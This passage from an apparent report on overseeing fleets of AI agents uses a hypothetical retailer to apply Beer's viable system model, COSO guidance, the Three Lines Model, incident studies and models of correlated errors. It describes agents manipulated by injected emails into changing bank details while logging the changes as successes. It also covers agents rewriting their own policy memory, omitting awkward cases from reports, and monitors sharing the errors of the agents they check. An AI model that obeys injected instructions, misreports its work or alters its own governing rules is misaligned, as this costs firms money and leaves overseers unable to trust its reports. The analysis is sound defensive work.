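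The drawback is that the other three units now share 15 reviewers. A drift spread thinly over all four units may also look too small to matter in any of them, so someone above the units has to pool their figures.

Beer's argument also assumes that local units know more than the center and can correct themselves. An agent meets the first condition because it has the details of its case. It is much less clear that an agent meets the second, since another copy of it would probably make the same mistake. This is a reason to give more autonomy to the whole unit, including its people, than to each agent.

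### Agents and people at the retailer

Agents could do part of the work in every function. One reasonable division for the retailer would be this:

| Function | Work for agents | Work for people |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Refunds, payments, prices and account updates within set limits | Cases that fall outside the limits |
| Coordination | Scheduling, locking shared records, finding instructions that conflict | Deciding which unit gives way when no rule settles it |
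| Daily management | Compiling reports, forecasting spending, drafting budgets | Setting goals and limits, suspending a unit |
| Scanning | Reading supplier notices, fraud warnings and new laws | Judging which changes matter |
| Policy | Drafting options, tracing the effects of past decisions | Choosing what the firm intends |

People should keep control of the firm's intention because it is the standard for judging whether behavior has drifted. If agents could change the intention as well as the behavior, the two might shift together, and nobody would have a fixed standard for noticing the drift.

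Below the policy level, the division of work between people and AI is more open to argument. *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (2025), which considers how generative AI could help universities assess their own research, assigns AI the repeatable evaluation tasks in daily management and keeps human judgment in coordination and policy. A retailer has less reason to keep people in coordination, because much of that work is stopping two agents from editing the same record.

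Firms are tempted to begin with operations and stop there, because savings are easiest to count there. Suppose that before the retailer had agents, its staff took 5,000 actions a day, and one in 1,000 raised a question no existing policy answered. That made five questions a day, and the managers could settle ten. If agents raise the total to 100,000 actions a day, there are 100 such questions. The managers still settle ten, and the agents answer the other 90 as best they can. If many of the 90 are the same question, one ruling will cover them. Otherwise the agents are making most of the firm's new policy, although nobody assigned them to do so.

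Beer stated the need for balance as a set of axioms, which require daily management and scanning to have equal variety and policy to absorb whatever the two leave unsettled. More agents in operations will upset this balance even if they all work well. The retailer can restore some capacity by putting agents into the other functions too, but those agents can also drift. If the agent that compiles the daily report starts leaving out awkward cases, the firm will look more orderly to managers than it is.

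### Many dashboards and no policy

Suppose the retailer has 500 agents and many dashboards. Over six weeks, one chart has shown refunds on late returns climbing from 4% of all refunds to 7%. The operations manager noticed in the second week. She could cut the refund budget or suspend the agents, but either would hurt customers with valid claims. The cause is a line about keeping loyal customers happy in shared instructions that marketing owns. A committee that meets once a quarter owns the returns policy. The founder, who used to run refunds himself, spends his evenings reopening individual cases.

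Diagnosing an organization with Beer's model means asking, for each function, what information arrived last month and who decided what as a result. In this case, operations is busy and quick. Coordination is weak, because marketing can change every agent's instructions without telling the refunds unit. The operations manager has excellent information but only two possible responses, both too blunt. Nobody checks competitors' terms, so the company doesn't know whether customers have come to expect longer deadlines.

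The committee is supposed to set policy, but in practice the founder has gone back to his old job. Beer thought this failure especially likely where scanning is missing. People in System Five have usually come up from System Three, and they feel uncomfortable with no clear duties "beyond being wise and pleasant". When something goes wrong lower down, they start working on the kind of problem they understand and don't return to policy. The firm can then react to events but cannot plan.

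Another dashboard would not help this retailer. Beer made a similar point about psychiatry, which had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so naming an illness more precisely did little to help manage it. In *Introducing RACK*, Belshaw summarizes an essay on the VSM and AI agents titled *Governance Is Not a Dashboard*, a title that would fit this case.

The retailer can fix this by naming one person who can change both the returns policy and the shared instructions within, say, two days, and by requiring marketing to send its edits through that person. Somebody should also spend an hour a week reviewing competitors' terms. The new policy owner may tell the agents to enforce the deadline, or may conclude that leniency brings customers back and make it the policy. Either decision ends the drift because the agents' behavior matches the firm's intentions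 again, but the operations manager had no authority to adopt leniency. The retailer can then check the fix by measuring how long it takes to change the instructions after a warning.

### The model applied to AI agents

Much of the recent writing connecting Beer's model with AI agents is argument. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that a highly general agent "is not necessarily a socially or institutionally viable one". In *FIELD STATION as a viable system*, Belshaw applies the model to a two-person firm that uses agents and finds that its field has plenty of operations but weak coordination and no real policy function. Kellogg made a similar complaint in *Viable Systems* in January 2026, writing that nearly all discussion of agents in 2025 had concerned System One.

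Kellogg has also built two agents, Strix and Lumen, and sorts their parts by Beer's functions. Git, a program that records every change to a set of files, and a work queue handle coordination. A spending cap belongs to System Three, and a stored statement of identity and values serves as policy. Kellogg reports that Lumen, a coding agent, was very active from the start but became useful and autonomous only once it had values to work from. This is one builder's impression, and no comparison supports it.

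Kellogg lets the agents rewrite their own stored memory, including the parts that govern their behavior. An overseer should be wary of this, because an agent can alter its own policy while it works. Strix also records its successes, and the record goes back into its memory as encouragement. Kellogg does rely on logs to check all this, reasoning that an agent may be described as honest in its memory but only the logs show whether it is.

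ViableOS, a program from March 2026, is closer to what a retailer would need. It generates instructions and permissions for an organization of agents, and its template for online shops has units for sourcing, the store, fulfillment and customer service. Operating agents may communicate only with the coordinator. The auditing agent can read but not change anything, and it runs on a different supplier's model to reduce the chance that it shares the operating agents' errors. An agent for System Five enforces the firm's values and prepares decisions for a human to make.

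ViableOS also checks whether a planned organization includes every function. The retailer in the diagnosis might well pass this check, since it had a policy committee. The program's 245 automated tests cover its code, not how a firm built this way performs.

Other prototypes are more experimental. Viable System Generator is a single agent with Beer's five functions as its architecture. It runs on a schedule and keeps its state between sessions. *the system inside the system* presents a software library that takes recursion much further than Espejo and Gill do, so that even a file editor can be a full system with its own intelligence.

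None of these projects measured whether agents organized by the five functions do better than the same agents organized some other way. The work on British research assessment comes closest because it includes an experiment, but the experiment is about using AI to judge research, and the work uses Beer's model only to interpret it. So a firm that adopts the model for its agents has to rely on evidence from organizations of people.

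### Evidence from firms and from Chile

The broadest test of the model is Schwaninger and Scheef's survey, *A Test of the Viable System Model* (2016). They gave out questionnaires at a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria, and got 261 usable responses, most from senior managers. Forty questions measured the strength of the five functions. For example, one asked whether a unit was responsible for its own profit and loss, and another asked whether the firm adapted its strategy after studying its surroundings.

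Viability is harder to measure, so Schwaninger and Scheef used a healthy organizational culture as a proxy. Each manager rated their firm's culture on 11 scales between opposites, such as open and closed, learning and nonlearning, or modest and arrogant.

Four of the five functions were associated with a healthier culture, after allowing for the firm's age and size. The standardized coefficients, which put the functions on a common scale, were 0.24 for policy, 0.21 for coordination, 0.15 for operations and 0.13 for scanning. The coefficient for daily management was −0.06 overall and −0.19 among firms with fewer than 50 people. Firms with more strong functions had healthier cultures, but unevenness between the functions made no detectable difference.

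That last result fits poorly with the claim that using agents only in operations unbalances a firm. It doesn't refute the claim, because the survey compared ordinary firms, with nothing like a twentyfold rise in one function's output while the others stayed the same. But the survey doesn't support the claim either, so the claim rests on Beer's theory and on arithmetic like that of the 90 unanswered questions.

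The evidence is weaker than Schwaninger and Scheef suggest when they conclude that their study "strongly corroborates" the model. The same manager rated both the functions and the culture, so a manager who liked the firm would tend to rate both highly. Some questions also nearly overlap, since adapting the strategy counts toward scanning and being adaptive counts toward viability. Results for the survey's three financial indicators were inconclusive. Schwaninger and Scheef acknowledge the problem of relying on a single respondent and call for other measures of viability.

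The claim that the functions are necessary and sufficient has a deeper problem, because every firm in the survey still existed. To test the claim, researchers would need to see whether firms lacking any one of the functions failed and whether firms with all five survived. A dissertation by Frost (2005), which Schwaninger and Scheef describe, came closer to this. It studied informal expert groups at Siemens and found a strong correlation between the five functions and how long the groups lasted. Crisan Tran (2006) surveyed start-ups and got ambiguous results, although scanning had a significant positive influence.

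Case studies are far more numerous, but Schwaninger and Scheef know of no published report of a failed application. Consultants have used the model for decades in many kinds of organization, so some projects must have failed, and the published record presumably leaves them out.

The largest application was in Chile. From 1971 to 1973, Beer and Espejo worked for Salvador Allende's government on Project Cybersyn, a plan to connect state-owned firms to the capital by telex and give officials a room for monitoring the economy. During a strike by truck owners in 1972, the government used the telex network to direct the transport that was still running. The coup of September 1973 ended the project. Cybersyn showed that a small team could build a fast reporting network across many firms with the technology of the day, and that officials found it useful in an emergency. It did not test the five functions,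 because the full system never ran long enough to judge and there was no similar economy without it for comparison. Beer himself did not claim that his applications were a "success" in the sense of massive change.

### Objections to the model

Some critics find the model too general, an objection Schwaninger and Scheef attribute to Amey (1986). Their own handling of the survey illustrates the problem. When daily management failed to show the expected effect, they suggested that firms now carry it out through teams and networks that their questions had missed. They may be right, but a model is hard to refute if missing functions can be explained away like this. Beer accepted that a scientific model must be falsifiable. Yet when people objected that any existing organization is viable by definition, he replied that its days might be numbered, a claim that can't be disproved because it gives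 no date.

A firm can avoid this problem by making the predictions itself. The retailer might predict that policy questions will stay open for more than two weeks without a named policy owner, and close within two days with one. If the new owner makes no difference, the retailer has learned that its diagnosis was wrong. This tests only one use of the model, the one that matters to a firm that wants to correct drift.

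In 1983, Werner Ulrich published a moral objection to the VSM. According to Schwaninger and Scheef, he considered it the epitome of a cybernetic logic that incapacitates and dominates people. The systems theorist Michael Jackson later analyzed and responded to such criticisms. Beer himself told critics who insisted that people have free will that people accept constraints when they take on a role, and can leave an oppressive system if they wish. This is a weak reply, because being free to resign doesn't give people a say in how the organization is run.

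Beer's thinking about purpose was better. He had assumed that System Five in Chile was President Allende, but Allende told him that it was the people. Beer came to regard naming the members of System Five as "a profoundly difficult job", because shareholders, employees, managers and customers will give different answers about what an organization is for. So the model has a place for purpose but no way to decide whose purpose should prevail. At the retailer, shareholders may see more generous refunds as drift, while customers may see them as overdue fairness. Agents also make the question of power more pressing. Clerks who think a policy is wrong can argue, work slowly or quit, and managers learn something from that. A firm that replaces them with agents loses most of this resistance, and the rest depends on 20 reviewers.

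The most important practical objection for oversight is that the model assumes operating units share the firm's goals. Beer knew that units compete for resources and that a subsidiary can act against its parent company. But his remedies, such as shared schedules and negotiated budgets, suit units that want a larger share of the firm's success. Espejo and Gill attribute inaccurate reports to personal bias and ordinary communication problems. They recommend infrequent, openly declared checks, so that staff see them as a sign of interest and don't become defensive.

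An AI agent has no job to lose if the retailer fails. It serves the firm's goals only as far as its training, instructions and limits make it do so, and an outsider may be able to redirect it. In drift A, the agents that change bank details at a thief's request are carrying out the thief's plan, yet they record each change as a successful routine update. Budgets, schedules and regular reports would look normal. The retailer therefore needs limits and checks that work even when a unit's reports about itself are false. Accountants have long designed their controls for that possibility.

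## What internal control requires and what firms have in place

### COSO's framework

The best-known framework for internal control dates from 2013, and COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) extends it to AI agents and other systems built on generative models. COSO doesn't tell firms which technology to use. It lists what a firm must have in place to meet its objectives reliably, as five components that together contain 17 principles:

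| Component | Principles | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Control environment | Integrity and ethics; board oversight; structure and authority; competence; accountability | Someone answers for each group of agents, and the board hears about them regularly |
| Risk assessment | Suitable objectives; analysis of risks; fraud; significant change | Staff work out how a thief could exploit agents that edit bank details |
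| Control activities | Choice of controls; general controls over technology; policies and procedures | The payment system refuses unconfirmed changes |
| Information and communication | Relevant, good-quality information; internal communication; external communication | Reviewers hear of new instructions before agents receive them |
| Monitoring activities | Ongoing or separate evaluations; reporting of deficiencies | Someone tests whether the payment system still refuses such changes |

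"Monitoring" in this framework mainly means checking that the controls still work. An AI monitor that blocks a bad payment is therefore a control activity, and the firm also has to check that the monitor still works.

COSO differs most clearly from Beer's model in its fraud principle. Beer's remedies suit units that want the firm to succeed, whereas the principle requires a firm to consider how insiders and outsiders might cheat it. The 2026 guidance adds synthetic records and the manipulation of models through crafted prompts as methods of fraud. A retailer that followed it would ask, before drift A began, what happens when a thief's email persuades an agent to change a supplier's bank details.

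### The Three Lines Model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association, has a separate model of who should be responsible for what. In 2003 a British financial regulator noted that many firms already used "three lines of defence", according to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026*. The IIA popularized the model internationally in 2013 and dropped "defense" from the name in 2020, because a firm also has to take risks to succeed. The IIA's *Statements of Position* dates the current version to July 8, 2026.

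Managers and operating staff form the first line. They own the risks of their work, and they design and run the controls. Specialists in areas such as risk and compliance form the second line, which supplies expertise, monitors the first line and challenges it. Internal audit is the third line. Internal auditors report to the board and make no management decisions, so that managers cannot easily suppress what they find (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

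The retailer's 20 reviewers could belong to the first or second line, depending on what they do. If they approve or reject individual refunds, they are part of operations, which is the first line. If they examine finished cases and challenge the managers about patterns, they are doing second-line work. They can't be the third line in either role while they report to the operations manager. The agents do first-line work too, but they can't own a risk in any useful sense, so the managers who deploy them have to own it.

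The risk-management writer Norman Marks thinks this kind of ambiguity has grown. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, he points out that an information security team both runs controls and challenges other people's, and that the 2026 text no longer gives or implies clear examples of who belongs in the second line. He also asks which decision by a board or senior manager the model would change. For the retailer, one answer is that the board would need a source of information about the agents other than the people who run them. But the model leaves the details open, partly by request. In *Society Submits Comment Letter on Draft Update to the Three Lines Model* (2026), Morrison reports that a society of governance professionals urged the IIA to keep the model conceptual and avoid anything firms might read as a prescription.

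### COSO's guidance on agents

COSO's 2026 guidance sorts AI systems into eight types by what they do, since products and vendors change quickly: extracting data, transforming data, processing transactions, orchestrating workflows, making judgments and forecasts, monitoring for anomalies, retrieving and summarizing information, and working with people through chat. A single refund at the retailer can involve four of these. The agent extracts the facts from a complaint, judges the claim, issues the payment, and sends anything unusual to a reviewer.

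Agents that carry out multi-step tasks come under workflow orchestration, and COSO wants each workflow to have a steward. Before a firm changes how its agents route work, it should simulate the change, test unusual cases and obtain approval from more than one person. It should then audit where the work went and track how often people overrode the agents or escalated a case.

These controls suit agents that mostly pass work from one person to another. COSO gives the example of a tool that sent part of an audit to a junior employee because of an incorrect tag. It advises firms to document the expected routing so that they can spot deviations, but an agent that chooses its own steps has no fixed route to document.

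The retailer would get more help from COSO's advice on processing transactions. Under that advice, the system completes a transaction only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold, and sends the rest to a review queue. The firm locks the settings and periodically repeats some of the work by hand. But COSO warns that generative AI can be "confidently wrong". An agent deceived by a thief's email may assign the new bank details as much confidence as any others. In drift A, the threshold could therefore let most of the 100 bad changes through, so the retailer would still need to confirm each change through another channel.

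COSO also calls for every AI tool to have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is accountable for the results. Firms should also assign responsibility for shared assets, including instructions that many agents use. This would have helped when refunds on late returns climbed, because the operations manager was accountable for refunds but couldn't change marketing's instructions.

For the same reason, COSO treats prompts, thresholds and data connections as settings that need version histories, approvals and plans for reversing a change. Marketing would have needed approval for its line about loyal customers. Even if the approver had missed the danger, the operations manager could have checked a short list of recent changes in the version history.

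A firm can only approve changes it knows about. COSO therefore wants vendors to notify firms of model updates, or firms to verify the updates independently, with the new assessment done before an update affects operations. In one of its cases, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in contracts. A quarterly check showed that a vendor's update to its text-recognition software had made the results worse, and the team restored the old version within 24 hours. With quarterly checks, however, the fault could have gone unnoticed for almost three months.

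In another case, a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing. An AI process that estimated expenses from past invoices then failed to record the monthly cost. No one at the firm had changed a prompt or a model, so there was no change for change control to detect. Accountants found the omission when they compared the month's results with what they expected. COSO names no firm in either case, so the cases are better as illustrations than as evidence of how well the controls work.

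### What COSO would measure

For transactions, COSO suggests tracking the share the system handles within tolerance, the age of unresolved exceptions, and how often people reverse or override the result. For agents' workflows, its metrics are the share of automatic approvals that comply with the rules, override and escalation rates, and the number of separation-of-duties conflicts. For AI monitors, its metrics include recall, precision (the share of flags that are correct), and the time taken to detect and close a case.

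COSO doesn't suggest target values for these metrics, and some are hard to interpret. A falling override rate may mean that the agents have improved or that the reviewers have stopped looking closely. For controls over financial reporting, COSO distinguishes a manager who approves a transaction by reading only the AI's output, which means the firm is relying on the AI, from someone who repeats the match between a payment and its documents, at least for a sample, which gives the firm separate evidence. The retailer could apply this distinction to its reviewers, since a reviewer who reads only an agent's summary of a refund has mostly learned the agent's account of it.

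A fixed tolerance can miss drift. In one of COSO's examples, a firm retrains a forecasting model, or restores an earlier version, if the error exceeds tolerance for two periods in a row. Suppose the retailer applied the same rule to return reasons, with a tolerance of errors in 1% of actions. Drift B, which raises the error rate only to 0.6%, would never trigger a response. The retailer would need another trigger for lasting changes in the rate, even within tolerance.

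COSO recognizes that a simple pass or fail suits these systems poorly. It expects firms to set tolerances for properties such as accuracy, data leakage, bias and how fast the model changes. These tolerances would work much like limits on Ashby's essential variables, and the firm still has to choose them.

### The frameworks compared

COSO, the IIA and Beer divided up the work of oversight for different purposes, so their categories match only roughly:

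| Job | COSO's framework | Three Lines Model | Beer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the firm's work | No component of its own | First line | Operations |
| Keeping units from obstructing one another | Partly, through internal communication | No specific role | Coordination |
| Setting limits and checking the work | Control activities | First line, with challenge from the second | Daily management |
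| Noticing outside change | Risk assessment | Mainly the second line | Scanning |
| Deciding what is acceptable | Control environment and choice of objectives | Board and senior management | Policy |
| Informing those who decide | Information and communication | Reports to management and the board | Channels between functions |
| Checking that oversight works | Monitoring activities | Internal audit | Daily management's audit channel |
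| Matching oversight to the load | No calculation | No calculation | A required balance, without units |

The accountants' frameworks give less attention to coordination than Beer did. COSO asks firms to tell dependent teams before a data rule changes, which prevents some surprises. But neither COSO nor the IIA clearly assigns anyone to find a loop like the one between the retailer's pricing and returns agents, in which both units may be following all their rules.

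The frameworks also differ in how they deal with outside change. COSO's risk assessment starts from the firm's objectives and identifies what might prevent the firm from achieving them. Beer's scanning can lead a firm to revise the objectives. If customers now expect longer return deadlines, a control system will keep treating late refunds as exceptions until someone with authority changes the policy.

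Beer's model lacks COSO's detail about evidence. Under COSO, the retailer would keep approvals, test results and a log of each fault, its cause, its correction and a later test of that correction. An outsider could use these records to establish whether a control had operated last month. Beer's model includes an audit channel, but it serves daily management. If those managers have ignored a warning or chosen a measure that makes them look good, the retailer needs the auditors of the Three Lines Model, who report to the board.

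### Does internal control measure capacity?

COSO's principle of competence requires people to be able to do their jobs, but doesn't address whether there are enough of them for the workload. COSO also says human checking should be proportionate to risk, but gives no way to work out whether the available people can do that much checking. Its guidance comes closest to a capacity calculation with service-level agreements for exception queues and measurements of the queues' size, age and clearance time.

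Such measurements reveal an overload only after it has begun. If a confidence threshold refers 2% of the retailer's actions, twice what the reviewers can examine, the queue grows by 1,000 cases a day. After five days, a new case waits another five days for review. The age of the queue will show the overload unless the reviewers hurry. If they halve the time they spend on each case, the queue stays short and the measurements look normal.

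The retailer could have foreseen the overload with a calculation that COSO doesn't request:

actions per day × share referred × minutes per case ≤ reviewers' minutes per day.

Twenty reviewers working eight hours have 9,600 minutes a day. At 9.6 minutes per case, they can review 1,000 cases, and a referral rate of 1% takes up all of their time. If the retailer also wants them to examine 400 random cases a day, the rate has to fall to 0.6%. The retailer can check whether reviewers will have enough time before it changes a threshold or launches more agents, and this check would fit naturally into COSO's existing rules for approving changes.

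The calculation covers only time, not whether reviewers can recognize a bad case or whether the threshold refers the right cases to them. Still, a firm can measure its queues, as COSO suggests, and do the arithmetic itself. This check is less than Ashby's law requires, but it is enough to rule out some plans.

### The CASE studies

Telukunta and colleagues tested their CASE framework against evidence about failures, tools and firms. They classified this evidence by the framework's four levels: single agents, groups of agents, teams of people and agents, and whole fleets.

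The first study covers 62 publicly documented incidents in which a system had planned and carried out several steps. The AI Incident Database supplied 35, and nearly all the others came from vendors' own analyses and researchers' disclosures. More than one level was involved in 51 incidents (82%). Human supervision was involved in 43 (69%), meaning that a human check existed but lacked the capacity, information or authority to work. The 69% therefore doesn't distinguish reviewers who had too many cases from those who had no power to act.

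Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 extracted the features of each case twice, using differently worded prompts, and fixed rules then assigned the levels. GPT-5.6-terra, a model from another company, repeated the coding. The first author settled the disagreements and recorded his reasons. Agreement on each incident's main level was reasonable. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.83 between the two prompts and 0.64 between the two companies' models.

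Agreement on the additional levels was much worse. The average overlap between the two models' lists was 0.173, on a scale from 0 (no level in common) to 1 (identical lists). This matters because all the incidents in the 82% figure, and nearly all of those in the 69%, have additional levels. Supervision was the main level in only two of the 62 incidents, partly because the coding rules assigned each incident to the earliest level at which a working control could have stopped it, and a well-designed agent could have stopped most of them. So the study gives fair support to the idea that failures often have several causes, but the exact percentages are fragile.

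The incidents also don't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents were running without trouble. Telukunta and colleagues describe the record as accelerating, but they count 37 incidents in 2025 and 11 in the first seven months of 2026, about half the monthly pace. Late reporting might explain the drop. The study is more useful for showing what kinds of failure occur. Money transfers caused by injected instructions were among the most common failures at the single-agent level, which makes drift A a realistic worry.

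The second study examined the public documentation of 22 tools for running and observing agents. It counted a tool as fully covering an area if the documentation described at least one relevant mechanism in operational detail, which is a low bar. Even so, no tool fully covered interactions between agents, and only three partly covered them. Eight tools fully covered human supervision. Seven of those were systems for building and running agents, while most tools for observing agents did not fully cover it. A firm that bought only filters and dashboards could therefore have little that helps a person intervene.

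Telukunta and colleagues go too far when they conclude that nothing on the market monitors interactions, because they reviewed only 22 tools and documentation can omit features. A firm can also adopt some of the mechanisms they looked for without buying a tool. For example, it can use different models for critical tasks, as ViableOS does for its auditing agent.

In the third study, the team scored 35 companies' use of agents from case studies, engineering blogs, conference talks and job advertisements. Each deployment received a score between 0 and 1 at every level. To stop strength at one level from hiding a gap at another, the overall score gave extra weight to the weakest:

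overall score = 0.6 × lowest score + 0.4 × average score.

Most deployments, 28 of the 35, scored 0.25 each for single agents, supervision and fleet operations and zero for interactions, which makes 0.075 overall. All 35 fell in the lowest of five bands, which ends at 0.25. With a zero for interactions, even perfect scores at the other three levels would have given a firm only 0.30 overall.

The coders counted any undisclosed practice as absent, so these scores reflect what firms publish more than what they do. Companies have good reasons not to disclose their controls, particularly those that guard against theft. Twenty-eight deployments in very different industries received identical scores, perhaps only because their publicity contained the same kinds of detail. Telukunta and colleagues rightly call their scores lower bounds, but they also calculate that fewer than 8.6% of comparable deployments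 have any mechanism for managing interactions. The case studies can't support that figure, because a firm may have such a mechanism without disclosing it.

The team had predicted that human supervision would usually be the weakest level, but the paper reports that interactions were weakest, or tied for weakest, in all 35 deployments. The study looked for evidence of practices such as escalation rules and override drills but didn't measure how many cases people could handle, so the result doesn't show that firms have enough supervisors.

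### What managers and auditors report

Surveys can cover practices that firms don't publish, but the answers depend on what managers know and how the questions are worded. The market research firm Vanson Bourne questioned 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that more than half of them said their AI could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. The sponsor appears to be Avanade, a technology consultancy whose chief executive comments on the results.

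That finding covers much more than agents, including predictive analytics and robotic process automation, in which software repeats steps that a person has specified. Ordinary automation has also always acted "within defined rules". The 87% in the title is the share who said that their organization needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. Few managers would disagree with such a statement about anything they run, and a consultancy has an incentive to publish their agreement. A narrower and more informative result is that, among companies that had deployed or expanded AI at speed, 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions.

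IBM (2026), with Oxford Economics, surveyed 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 countries and territories between January and April. News outlets reported one of its main results differently. According to ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*, two-thirds must take responsibility for AI systems that they "can't realistically supervise". CIO Dive described them as accountable for systems that they "do not fully control". CIO Dive's version is a much weaker claim, since few executives fully control anything they are responsible for. In the same survey, 70% said that teams were deploying AI faster than the IT department could track, and 11% felt completely prepared for the expected scale of agents. IBM sells AI and products for governing it, so it benefits if customers believe that agents are spreading fast and that their controls are inadequate.

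In its other survey, IBM asked more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East more directly about agents. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 35% said they had agents in production and 37% said their governance was designed to scale with agents. Eight in ten said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top management in the past year, but only 40% of those organizations said they had changed a governance policy or framework in response. Some incidents may not have required such a change, but COSO would still expect each firm to look for the cause and record what it corrected.

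Auditors have begun to examine these systems. Loupe's *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (2026) reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI in their audit plans, which may mean anything from an interview to a thorough test of the controls. In *AI in the Audit Room* (2026), Klokner writes that most organizations have an AI policy but far fewer test whether it works, and that internal audit often finds errors only after they have reached the board, a regulator or the public. O'Bannon's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (2026) reports that 27% "actually are". The gap fits Klokner's account, but its size depends on how readiness is defined.

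The different lines also seldom pool what they learn. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software. Only 9% said their organization had a mature system for combining the work of these functions, while 60% said theirs had not started or was at an early stage. At the retailer, reviewers, fraud specialists and auditors could each see a few odd changes to bank details without anyone adding them up.

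COSO requires each firm to name an owner who has the authority to act. In IBM's survey of Europe and the Middle East, 98% of executives said their firm had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. Yet when asked which role is responsible for harm caused by agents, only 17% chose the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. Gibson takes this as a lack of consensus on accountability, but disagreement across firms does not show that firms fail COSO's requirement, since one firm may sensibly choose its operations chief and another its technology chief. The Vanson Bourne survey comes closer to testing whether firms meet the requirement, and 37% of the respondents Pogorelec describes said AI had confused who owns a decision.

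## Dividing authority among agents

Once a firm has decided which person is accountable for a decision, it has to decide which agents may make it and what they may do without asking permission. Agents with less authority need less oversight, but each division of work adds a handover that can go wrong, and every agent in a team can do its own part while none takes responsibility for the overall result.

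### Limits set in advance

The retailer can tell its refund agents never to pay out more than $200, or set the payment system to reject any refund above $200. A persuasive email may lead an agent to ignore its instructions, but it can't change the payment system's limit. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of restriction, enforced outside the model, among the specific challenges that agents pose for compliance with the European Union's AI Act.

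The simplest limit is on permissions. Only the agents that pay suppliers need to edit bank details, so if the retailer denies that permission to the other three units, a thief who emails one of them can't get it to change the details. But when a refund agent notices halfway through a return that a supplier's account number is out of date, it has to pass the case to another agent, which starts without the context and may have a long queue.

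Caps limit how much damage agents can do with the permissions they have. Suppose 200 agents issue refunds and each may pay out up to $1,000 a day. A fault in one agent costs at most $1,000 a day, but a model update that makes all 200 overpay could cost $200,000 a day. A daily cap of $60,000 on the whole group would limit that loss whatever its cause. If refunds normally come to $40,000 a day, the agents will seldom reach the cap. But they will reach it on the day a manufacturer recalls a washing machine, and customers with valid claims will have to wait until someone raises it. Three refunds of $200 will also get around a $200 cap on single refunds unless the system adds up what each customer has received.

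Telukunta and colleagues would let such limits change through an error budget, an idea from software operations, where engineers agree in advance how much failure a service may have. For agents, the budget is measured in bad decisions. Agents lose autonomy as they use up the budget and regain it as their record improves. This spares reliable agents some unnecessary limits, but it works only if someone finds the errors. In drift A, the agents log every change of bank details as a success, so they would keep their full autonomy while the organization lost money.

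Giving each agent its own identity lets a firm enforce limits on one agent at a time. If 500 agents share a login, the logs can't show which of them changed an account, and the firm can stop the faulty one only by stopping all 500. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast-maturing set of tools for this. Microsoft has a product for managing agents' identities. NVIDIA has one that confines each agent to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and can quarantine any agent that tries to leave. The paper notes that such tools can prove an agent had technical authorization but not who is legally responsible for what it did. The drawback of separate identities is mostly administrative, because someone has to issue, renew and withdraw 500 sets of credentials, and an agent stops working if its credentials expire by mistake.

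Human approval takes the most staff time per action, so it makes sense to reserve it for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. In Anthropic's study of customers' agents, only 0.8% of tool calls looked irreversible. If the same share of the retailer's actions needed approval, that would be 800 a day, and the 20 reviewers would have time for 200 other cases. This is a rough estimate, because a tool call is a smaller unit than one of the retailer's actions. Whether an action is reversible also depends on timing. The retailer can correct a wrong price cheaply within a minute, but not after a thousand customers have paid it. Approval also delays good actions, so a payment that needs a signature on Friday evening may not go out until Monday.

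### Separation of duties

Accountants rely on separation of duties so that theft takes two dishonest people and a mistake gets through only if a second person misses it.

Suppose the retailer's agents err in 1% of their 100,000 daily actions, and an independent checker reviews every action but misses 1% of the errors. The agents would make 1,000 errors a day, and ten would get through. If the checker instead ran on the same model as the agents, tended to misread the same emails, and so missed half the errors, 500 a day would get through. An auditor who looked only at which agent approved which action would find the two arrangements equally sound.

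The calculation depends on how strongly the two parties' errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. If two judges of the same cases have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the rate for independent errors, and the second is what the correlation adds. If both judges are wrong in 1% of cases, the first term is 0.01% and the second is ρ × 0.99%. A correlation of 0.1 therefore raises the joint error rate to about 0.11%, eleven times the independent rate. A correlation of about 0.5 gives the 0.5% in the example. When errors are rare, even a weak correlation accounts for most of the errors that get past both judges.

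### How alike models' errors are

Researchers have measured these correlations mainly on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, versus a third if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, versus about 13% by chance.

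Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies, which is a problem for a firm that hopes to pair two of the best. Errors can be even more similar in specialized work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

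Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The effective number of independent votes among n judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between pairs of judges. Kohli measured r at 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. However many such judges a firm added, it could not get beyond about 2.6.

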